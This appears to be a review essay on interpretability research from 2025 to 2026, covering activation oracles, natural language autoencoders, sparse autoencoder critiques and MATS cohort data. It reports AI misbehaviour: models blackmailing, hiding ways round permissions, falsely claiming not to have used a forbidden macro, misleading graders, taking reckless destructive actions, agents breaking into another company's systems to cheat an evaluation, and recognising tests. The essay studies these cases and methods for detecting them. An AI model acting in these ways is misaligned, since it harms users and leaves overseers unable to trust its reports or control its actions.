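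Google DeepMind's favourite example, the work on Sonnet 4.5, complicates its advice further because, by DeepMind's account, that work did not begin with a proxy task. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered the model towards thinking it was in real use to see what would happen, and noticed that it blackmailed people more often. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide along the way. A task can even do harm here, because researchers who tried to maximise the misbehaviour could no longer treat it as a measurement. DeepMind attributed Lindsey's success to his good judgement and his team's early access to new models and private data, and expected most readers to have neither advantage.

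### What each programme offers an entrant

DeepMind offers newcomers a long list of problems and quick feedback. In a companion post, the team suggests explaining strange behaviour in current models, improving probes that detect misuse, comparing a model before and after training, and searching large collections of model output for surprises. The simplest methods need little computing power, so people outside the big companies can use them. The team often recommends that early-stage researchers choose a provisional task, work on it for a few days, and change it if they have found a better one. It considers pure exploration harder because exploration depends more on judging which ideas are worth following.

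The team also does not regard very small models such as GPT-2 Small, on which students had done much of their work, as good places to explore freely. It wants a more convincing link to safety before anyone spends months on them. It takes the same view of models with planted flaws, except those built to test one particular thing. Some of the team's best material is also private. The team found signs that Gemini 3 Pro had noticed when it was being tested, but it did so by reading transcripts from the model's training, which outsiders can't see.

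Someone who accepts all this may end up doing little interpretability. DeepMind readily admitted that its programme was broader than mechanistic interpretability and that it didn't much care what people called the team. The shutdown study required reading carefully and choosing a good prompt, which a newcomer could learn to do without studying superposition.

Gao's programme still focuses on small models. His team released its sparse models, the circuits it had found and the code for viewing them, so a student can check a published explanation connection by connection or look for a new one. A circuit that can be explained in about a day suits a first project. The work may stay useful after current models are obsolete, and it is the closest to what first drew many people to the field.

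In return, entrants have to accept that the whole effort may fail and that a correct result may have no use for years. Gao also warned that people have little reason to write papers that apply stricter tests, because a stricter test usually makes a circuit look no more impressive than one already published. This problem matters more to students than to established researchers. He wanted the field to value rigour more, but a newcomer who needs a publication can't bring that about alone.

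Potts had suggested that interpretability should become less dependent on AI safety. He was optimistic that it would contribute to safety in the long run, but in August 2025 he still had no success to point to. When ChatGPT became absurdly flattering that spring, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without finding any circuit. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which appeared in September 2025, is closer to the success he was missing, though it didn't involve a circuit either. Potts also wanted researchers to study problems that people care about in other fields, including linguistics and the design of better models. That gives students drawn to the science a reason to pursue it without promising that it will make AI safe.

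## New tools and the approach of 2027, during 2026

In December 2025, when Gao and Google DeepMind's team published their rival programmes, *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more direct way to read activations. The group trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. Two of its members had already shaped the debate over sparse autoencoders: Subhash Kantamneni had co-led the test on 113 datasets, and Sam Marks had run Anthropic's auditing game.

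### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model that researchers want to study. They run the original model on some text and record its activations $v_i$ at one or more tokens. They then give the oracle a prompt containing a layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question, such as whether a film review is positive. After the oracle's second layer, each recorded activation is added to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

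$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added arrow the same length as the oracle's own activation, so activations from different layers have a similar effect.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some come from conversations in which the original model was instructed to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle has to answer questions about that behavior. Others are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing collections. In the rest, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 tokens and has to predict the tokens just before or after them. This last task needs no labels, so researchers can use any text. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only about ten hours on one graphics processor.

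Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets, including the Taboo models from Cywiński's MATS project. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. They named the secret Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that secretly follow a coded instruction in the prompt, the oracles scored 59% against 52%. The team also subtracted a model's activations before fine-tuning from its activations afterwards and asked the oracles what had changed. The oracles did about as well as a method that needed separate tuning for each model.

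Oracles matched or beat every other method on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, they did worse than a trick that doesn't use activations, in which the researcher gets the model to continue a message beginning "The secret is". An oracle that misses four words out of five is also far from a reliable detector. Its main advantage is convenience, since a researcher can ask it a new question without building a new tool.

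High scores can also be misleading. An activation often preserves much of the surrounding text, so an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion. The Taboo test partly avoids the problem because the secret word never appears in the text, but an oracle could use text inversion to answer a question about the mood of a review. The same paper finds faults in two of the three kinds of training data and proposes remedies including better conversations, activations from several layers at once, and text that the studied model wrote itself. According to the paper, the largest gains are likely to come from a better training task that needs no labels.

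### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues. Like a sparse autoencoder, their method turns an activation into something readable and then rebuilds the activation from it, but it uses a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of latents.

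The method uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces an activation $R(z)$. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by trial and error because words can't be adjusted by small amounts. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to lower reconstruction error more likely.

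This loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English. In some early experiments, they turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The team prevented this by first training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and by penalizing the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. After the training on summaries, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%.

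The best example of what the descriptions can do came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. An oracle could have confirmed that the model associated the user with Russian, but only if someone had thought to ask.

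### How much of a description is invented

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were right more often than names or quotations, and that statements repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes. False statements stayed about as common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

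Reading the text is enough to check a statement about the text, but not a statement about what the model was "thinking". Yogesh's objection applies here because the verbalizer is a full language model and can infer more than the activation contains, whereas a linear probe only multiplies and adds.

Two experiments address part of the worry. In one, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the two copies were probably not communicating in a hidden code.

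In the other, the team changed a description and checked whether the model's behaviour changed with it. Opus 4.6 had to finish the "grab it" couplet from Anthropic's earlier study of rhymes, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", changed related words too, and ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model along the difference between the two results. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and about half the time it produced the intended rhyme, with "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something that affects what the model writes, though other sentences in it could still be false.

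Oracles may be harder to trust, because the question suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10%. One oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names when it was asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks.

### The auditing game without the training data

The most important test of the natural language autoencoder used the model from Anthropic's auditing game. The model had a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, and critics had objected that auditors could find this goal by searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an automated auditor from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tested it with different sets of tools. It could find the goal using only the autoencoder's descriptions and conversation with the model. In a typical success,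 the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included unnecessary chocolate, and read a description that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the auditor with any set of tools. They had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea behind it. In this comparison, the team trained both kinds of autoencoder on general data without the documents about the biases.

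The result answers the critics' main objection, but the test favoured the new method in some ways. The team started the verbalizer from the flawed model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the biases. A description might therefore reveal what the model knows in general rather than what a particular activation contains. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know why the model gave a certain answer, though it matters little to a company looking for a hidden goal.

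The choice of layer mattered too. The team used a layer where earlier circuit tracing had found a latent for the biases. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose. When the auditor could search only the documents from the model's first stage of training, an ordinary search worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

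The computation required also limits how widely companies can use the method. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. Each activation then takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for transcripts beyond about 10,000 tokens, and many real transcripts are longer. Outsiders can avoid the training, since Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* links to an online tool for exploring descriptions of several open models.

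### Better autoencoders and a harder test for them

Google DeepMind also kept working on sparse autoencoders. On 19 December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work that used autoencoders to study circuits and complex behaviour. The collection covers every layer. It also includes transcoders and models that follow latents across several layers, which outsiders need to trace the steps of a computation.

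According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every autoencoder for a model without chat training has a version fine-tuned for the chat model. This addresses one complaint from the test on harmful requests, but fine-tuned autoencoders still did worse than a linear probe in that test, so there is little reason to expect the new versions to outperform one. Google DeepMind (2025) hoped that others would use the collection to study jailbreaks, invented facts and flattery.

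Besides its experiment on artificial data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares normal autoencoders with partly random versions on real models. One version keeps the decoder's directions fixed at random values and trains the rest. Another fixes the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. In a milder version, the decoder's directions can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

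The mild version nearly matched normal autoencoders. It scored 0.87 against their 0.90 on automatic tests of whether people could understand the latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact in a model while leaving related facts alone. However, its directions were not simply random, because a similarity of 0.8 to the random start leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction of length one can keep 0.8 of its random start and add 0.6 of any perpendicular direction learned in training.

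The stricter versions gave more mixed results. With fully random decoder directions, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, so training the directions clearly helped with both. But for detecting a concept with a single latent, random directions did as well as learned ones, at 0.70 each, probably because an autoencoder with more than 70,000 latents will contain some that match almost any common concept by chance. A student who finds a latent that predicts a label therefore has to show that a partly random autoencoder doesn't contain an equally good one.

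The experiment on artificial data also showed that when some features were much more common than others, autoencoders recovered almost only the most common ones. The best design, TopK, found 43% of the features in that case, compared with 99.9% when all were equally common. An auditor may care most about a concept that is rarely active, such as a plan to deceive. The paper presents its results as a criticism of the tests researchers use, not as a verdict on the method.

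### How small a model can researchers fully explain?

*AlgZoo* posed a sobering challenge to people who still wanted full understanding. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on the theory of AI alignment, released this set of tiny models after the debate between Gao and DeepMind. The models are transformers and recurrent networks (which read their input one item at a time) that perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

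ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. It argues in *AlgZoo* that before anyone can fully understand a model with billions of parameters, it should be fairly easy to understand one with a few hundred. This argument makes Gao's goal look distant, but it bears less on partial understanding, since Lindsey and colleagues could follow the step from Dallas to Texas in a commercial model without explaining everything else in it.

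Parameter decomposition, the method that Lee Sharkey's team prefers to sparse autoencoders, tries to make full explanations easier by dividing up the weights. A small example shows the idea. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 1), the second piece gives zero and the first gives the whole output, (4, 4). On (1, −1), the first piece gives zero and the second gives (2, −2). If the layer only receives multiples of these two inputs, it performs two separate computations, which is hard to see from the numbers 3 and 1. Parameter decomposition searches for pieces like these, most of which can be removed on any one input without changing the result.

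Sharkey's claims for the method are about how well it divides a network into pieces. They would matter more for the 2027 goal if an auditor could use those pieces to find a flaw that other methods miss.

### What Anthropic found inside its 2026 models

Anthropic's reports on its own models are the best evidence of whether interpretability is starting to detect real problems. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company studied a model that wrote that it suspected it was being tested. With Opus 4.6, whose system card Anthropic published in February 2026, researchers could also look for suspicions the model did not write down.

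Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model judge whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, they found at least one such description in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its writing. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports such descriptions in 26% of transcripts from one well-known programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations with users.

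Each transcript had 50 descriptions, so if the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would contain a false alarm. In a sample of 50 ordinary programming sessions, the method flagged two, and both were about designing tests. The measure also fell when the team made the tests more realistic, as it should if it tracks the model's suspicions. But on a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did, probably because the 50 tokens sampled from several thousand missed the relevant passage. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons and plan to include it in future audits.

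In other cases, interpretability explained a problem that researchers had already noticed. Automated tests of behaviour had found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team doubted that it had planned to deceive anyone. Google DeepMind had hoped for this kind of explanation from interpretability.

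Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Its system card has sections on what happened inside the model when it hid a way round its permissions, and when it hid its access to the correct answer to a task. During training, the model also used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its program saying it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about this.

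This work regularly used sparse autoencoders. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card, an automatic system sampled transcripts during training and monitored them using latents for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, lists latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Autoencoders take much less compute to run than natural language descriptions, so they suit a first search through large numbers of transcripts.

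Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5 system card that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were wrong. The model also recognised tests and reasoned about grading at significant rates, without always saying so. These findings are useful to a developer, but detecting the problems doesn't remove them.

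In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Fable 5, the company's strongest generally available model, as very low. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". The company said that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It learned about these risks from the models' behaviour rather than from a scan that warned of them beforehand.

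### Goodfire becomes an assessor

Other companies also turned to interpretability after incidents. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes how, in July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. In September, Goodfire reported that it had found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. It built probes to detect the signal while a model is running. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, but its choice of probes over sparse autoencoders to monitor models at scale is notable because it is a leading interpretability company.

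On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The others were Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that OpenAI had not given them the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

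Goodfire's independence is also open to question. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with the company several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the security breaches. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has also invested in Goodfire. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and such rules are clearly needed here.

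### What "most model problems" would have to mean

Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The findings of 2026 show that it can detect some, but these are individual cases and don't show what share of all problems it can detect. To make the goal checkable, Anthropic would have to decide in advance what counts as a problem and how serious it must be. If answering in Russian and deceiving a grader each count as one problem, a company could reach "most" by finding many harmless faults and missing the dangerous ones.

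It would also have to define detection. In the case of the rigged tool, behavioural tests found the problem and interpretability helped explain it. Counting that as a detection would make the goal much easier to reach. A stricter definition would count only problems that auditors flagged by looking inside the model, without being told where to look. The definition of "reliably" would also need to limit false alarms, because a tool could catch every problem by flagging every transcript.

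The hardest part is estimating the total number of problems. Researchers can plant a known number of flaws, but they may choose flaws that suit their tools. Another approach comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one team finds 40 problems by testing behaviour. A separate team looks only inside the model and finds 30, including 20 of the first team's 40. If the second team found the same share of all problems, which is half, the total is about twice 30, or 60.

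This estimate works only if finding a problem one way doesn't make finding it the other way more likely. Anthropic's researchers often use their tools on transcripts that have already attracted attention, which increases the overlap and makes interpretability look better than it is. Both teams may also miss the same well-hidden problems, which would make the estimated total too low. A fair count would need teams that don't share results until the end, and a later check against problems found after release.

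"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. In early December 2026, Anthropic had less than a month left under the first meaning, and its published results did not show that it had reached the goal. Under the second, it had another year and much better tools than in April 2025. Embedded assessors could run the comparison during that year if companies let them examine a model's internals before seeing the results of other tests.

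## Whether entrants' numbers and choices changed, 2024 to 2026

The doubts about sparse autoencoders could have reduced the number of people who wanted to enter interpretability or the number of places training programmes offered in it, or they could have led the same number of newcomers to choose other projects. These can change independently, since a programme can cut its places while more people apply. Most of the public evidence comes from MATS, the fellowship where newcomers did much of the research for and against sparse autoencoders. MATS is selective, so its records are weak evidence about people who study alone or enter through a university.

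### Why MATS cut its interpretability places

Interpretability was the largest research area in the MATS cohort of January to March 2024. Ryan Kidd, one of the programme's directors, wrote in a comment on MATS's review of the cohort that 44% of participants had worked on it. Another 18% had worked on evaluations and demonstrations, which test or show what models can do, and 17% on oversight and control. Mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of the final talks.

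In May 2024 Drew, Kidd and Vaughan (2024) wrote in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that mechanistic interpretability had been "relatively over-represented". They planned to reduce its share of the programme and do more on evaluations, scalable oversight and control. They wanted to support varied research directions, so that some would succeed if others didn't, and did not say that interpretability's methods had failed. They also worried that choosing too many mentors of one kind could unintentionally change what the field worked on, because MATS took about 60 people at a time and they estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers.

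Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet that same month, when enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders was close to its height. Google DeepMind published its post about stepping back from them ten months later.

The cut shows clearly in the cohort that began in January 2025, which MATS describes as a deliberate rebalancing. MATS published how many mentors applied in each area, how many it accepted, and how many participants they took:

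| Research area | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 8 |

More mentors applied in interpretability than in any other area, but MATS accepted 29% of them, compared with 61% in oversight and control. At the overall acceptance rate of 44%, interpretability would have had about 11 mentors instead of seven. The number of people in the MATS cohort working on interpretability fell from about 28 in early 2024 to 18 in early 2025, although the cohort grew from 63 to 77.

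The selection of mentors explains only part of that fall. If mentors in every field had been accepted at the same rate, interpretability would still have had about 28% of the mentors, far less than its 44% share of participants the year before. So other things had also changed, such as which mentors applied or how many participants each one took.

MATS announced the cut in May 2024 and completed it by January 2025, so DeepMind's post can't have caused it. Earlier doubts may have contributed. MATS had 12 advisers rate the mentors out of 10, generally accepted those who scored at least 7, and chose among those between 5 and 7 partly for variety. Half of the advisers, including Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, worked on interpretability. By then researchers had described feature absorption, and Nanda dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024. The ratings are private,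 so outsiders can't tell whether these doubts lowered any mentor's score.

Interpretability's share stayed low in summer 2025. MATS (2025) sorted that cohort's research posters by area, and 11 were in interpretability, about a sixth of the total, compared with 21 in oversight and control and 14 in evaluations. Shares of projects, participants and posters are not strictly comparable, but the 44% in early 2024 looks more like a peak than the normal level. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, mechanistic interpretability made up only a fifth of final projects in summer 2023, while evaluations and demonstrations made up a third.

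### How many people applied

Most of the figures on applications come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026 and meant to help plan the autumn round. The analyses are unsigned, but whoever produced them had access to the programme's application records and mentors' private evaluations, so they probably came from MATS or someone working with it. A technical note mentions CLAUDE.md, the usual name for a file of instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant, which suggests that an AI model did some of the work.

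The commentary in the MATS analyses is unreliable in places. *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* includes a takeaway that the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree has grown, but its table shows a fall from 44% to 35%. For summer 2026, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 804 people at the final stage, whereas *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* gives 1,059. The basic counts look more reliable. For example, the analyses report 126 offers, which fits the 120 places in MATS's *Summer 2026* announcement.

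This table combines those counts with MATS's earlier reports. The winter 2024 figure comes from the retrospective and may be based on a different definition of an application.

| Cohort | Applications | Participants | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024 | 429 | 63 | 44% of participants |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | about 90 | no figure |
| Winter 2025 | 878 | 77 | 23% of participants |
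| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | about a sixth of posters |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | no figure | no figure |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | about 120 | no figure |

Summer rounds attract more people, so it is fairer to compare winter rounds with each other. MATS received 48% more applications for winter 2026 than for winter 2025. Applications for winter 2026 closed on 2 October 2025, a month after Nanda published his new guide. Interest in MATS as a whole had not fallen, but the total covers every research area, so it doesn't show whether interest in interpretability changed.

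The apparent jump in applications between summer 2025 and summer 2026 may only reflect a change in how they were counted. Earlier applicants applied directly to particular mentors, who often set demanding questions. In 2026 everyone began with a general form, and the 2,210 applicants counted include people who went no further. In summer 2025 MATS accepted about 7% of the people who completed every stage and 4.3% of those who entered the first. With 98 participants, the second rate implies nearly 2,300 people at the first stage, slightly more than in 2026.

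Interest in interpretability is harder to follow because MATS stopped treating it as a separate area. MATS now places it in a broad "Empirical" track for research that uses machine-learning experiments, which also includes control, oversight and evaluations. Of the 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, not counting duplicates, 1,683 applied to that track.

The best figures by topic come from the final stage of that round, when applicants chose particular mentors. *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* counts 604 people who applied to at least one of eight interpretability streams, compared with 699 for 11 streams on dangerous capabilities and 627 for 13 on control and oversight. Many people are counted in more than one group. The interpretability count is also too low because it leaves out Nanda's stream, which has its own selection process.

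More than a year after DeepMind's post, over half of the people at the final stage applied to work on interpretability, whichever total for that stage is right. An interpretability stream received the most applications of any stream, 396. Interpretability places were also slightly harder to get, as mentors shortlisted 6.8% of their applicants, compared with 9.4% in control and oversight.

These figures rule out a collapse but not a decline, because there is no matching count from 2024 or early 2025 and the share could have been higher before the doubts spread. The category's meaning had also changed, since by 2026 an interpretability mentor might welcome someone who only wanted to study a model's written reasoning. ARENA's small surveys are weak evidence of some loss of interest.

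MIT Technology Review named mechanistic interpretability one of its ten breakthrough technologies for 2026, which shows that the field's reputation among outsiders survived the bad results of 2025. The listing may have attracted newcomers who had never heard of those results, but it is poor evidence of how many people changed their plans.

### What entrants worked on

The clearest change is in the projects. MATS's page on the summer 2024 cohort lists at least three papers on improving or measuring sparse autoencoders. One introduced BatchTopK, a design that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of activations but lets the number vary from one activation to the next. It reconstructed activations more accurately than ordinary TopK autoencoders. Another proposed choosing autoencoders by how concisely they let someone describe an activation, and the third suggested new ways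 to score them.

Only one of the 11 interpretability posters from summer 2025 named sparse autoencoders in its title or summary. Lily Sun and Nick Jiang used them to analyse collections of text, for example by finding differences between two datasets and grouping similar documents. Peng and colleagues had recommended this kind of discovery that June. Other posters dealt with secrets planted in models, emergent misalignment, the steps in a model's written reasoning, and ways to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested.

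A list of papers and a list of posters are different kinds of record, and both cover only one programme. Six of the 11 posters also came from groups led by Nanda or Arthur Conmy, both of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and participants usually work on something their mentor has suggested or approved. The change shows that a few influential mentors altered their plans, but it is weaker evidence that newcomers reached the same conclusion independently.

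The boundaries between areas had also blurred. MATS's evaluations category included a project that used probes and steering to study how a model represents itself, and its oversight and control category included one on whether models can learn to evade activation monitors. A poster classed as interpretability described using simple programs built around language models to find biases in reward models. Counting only the interpretability posters would miss people who still used interpretability tools in other areas.

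A later applicant's experience suggests that newcomers had moved on to another kind of autoencoder. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026) describes an application for autumn 2026 that included an essay on natural language autoencoders for an Anthropic stream. The applicant later thought the topic was a mistake, because so many people were discussing it at the time, and advised others to pick one that fewer applicants would choose. This is one person's impression, but it fits Nanda's description of a field with fads.

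### Estimates of the workforce

Many established researchers still worked on sparse autoencoders in 2025. *Sparse Coding*, an entry in that year's shallow review of technical AI safety research, lists 50 to 100 full-time equivalents working on them and related methods. *Other interpretability*, the entry for work that fits no other category, including pragmatic interpretability, lists 30 to 60.

Goodfire's chief executive and Nanda had estimated the whole field at roughly 150 to 200 people, so between a quarter and two-thirds of interpretability researchers could have been working on sparse coding. A drop from 90 people to 60 would still fit within the estimate's range. The review can therefore show that researchers had not abandoned the method, but not whether people were leaving it.

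Its list of publications has a similar problem. The 43 works on sparse coding include critical papers, such as those by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Paulo and Belrose. Criticism of a method raises the count as much as work extending it, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean the field is healthy. Papers also appear months after people choose their projects, so many of those from 2025 reflect decisions made in 2024. A better count would sort workshop submissions by year and purpose, separating papers that design autoencoders from those that test them or use them for something else.

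### Other reasons for newcomers to choose differently

Evaluations and oversight were also growing for reasons unrelated to the doubts about sparse autoencoders. In the comments on MATS's 2024 review, Kidd and others pointed to the new government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, which needed people to test models. One commenter noted that ERA, another fellowship, was giving two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance. Reasoning models then created research questions that had barely existed in early 2024. Several of the oversight posters from summer 2025 were about whether a model can hide its intentions from someone who reads its chain of thought, a question that could have attracted a student with no opinion about sparse autoencoders.

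Job prospects also affect what newcomers choose to study. In a MATS survey of the early 2024 cohort, the most popular employers were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd thought this was partly because those companies had the leading teams in interpretability and oversight. A commenter replied that the influence probably ran both ways, since people also choose research valued by the companies they want to work for. If so, DeepMind's decision could have moved students away from sparse autoencoders even if they found its evidence unconvincing, because it changed what a likely employer wanted. Anthropic's continued use of the method would have had the opposite effect.

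Interpretability's share of newcomers can fall even as more people choose it, if AI safety as a whole grows faster. For example, if 40 of 100 newcomers choose it one year and 50 of 200 the next, its share drops from 40% to 25%. This can't explain the cut at MATS in January 2025, where the number of people in interpretability also fell, but it could explain part of any later fall in interpretability's share of the field.

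AI systems can also now do much of what a beginner used to do. A coding agent can write most of the code for a typical first project of 2024, such as a slightly altered autoencoder, so submitting one is weaker evidence of a newcomer's ability. MATS tested general programming in its early 2024 round. According to the applicant for autumn 2026, that round's coding test mainly required people to write good evaluations of a language model's output, with an AI assistant available.

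That change may have another cause, because in the analyses of MATS's selection, scores on the old programming test helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Easier coding should also affect beginners' projects in every empirical area. It could explain why people stopped making small improvements to autoencoders, but not why they would leave interpretability for control.

MATS's own choices remain the best-documented influence. One commenter on the 2024 review wrote that participants' interests were "a function of the program and its selection process". Someone who wanted to work on interpretability in January 2025 but got a place in control would appear in the figures as having chosen control.

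### A comparison that could isolate the doubts

The simplest approach would be to compare what applicants asked to work on before and after March 2025, rather than what they ended up doing. Even then, a change might have come from the jobs available or from new kinds of model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that applications to interpretability streams rose by 20% and those to control streams by 50%. Doubts about sparse autoencoders might explain the slower growth in interpretability, but so might a large number of new jobs in control.

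Comparing topics within interpretability would remove some of these influences. If 40% of proposals to interpretability mentors involved sparse autoencoders before March 2025 and 15% did afterwards, while the number of proposals on other interpretability topics held steady, general growth or a shortage of interpretability jobs would be a poor explanation. The mentors would have to be the same in both periods, because applicants tailor their proposals to particular mentors. Nanda's stream could supply unusually good data because its applicants attempt a research problem they choose themselves. But he has told them which problems he prefers, so recent applicants may have followed his preferences rather than the evidence.

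Because each round attracts different people, MATS could look at those who applied more than once and check whether the same person proposed a project on sparse autoencoders in 2024 and something else in 2026. The strongest test would be an experiment in which a course gave a randomly chosen half of its students the negative results before they picked a project, and gave the other half the same reading afterwards. If the first group chose sparse autoencoders less often, the negative results would be the likely reason, since both groups would face the same job market, mentors and AI tools.

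Nobody appears to have published any of these comparisons. The MATS analyses drew on applications from five cohorts and report how applicants' numbers, education and student status changed, but not whether their research interests did.
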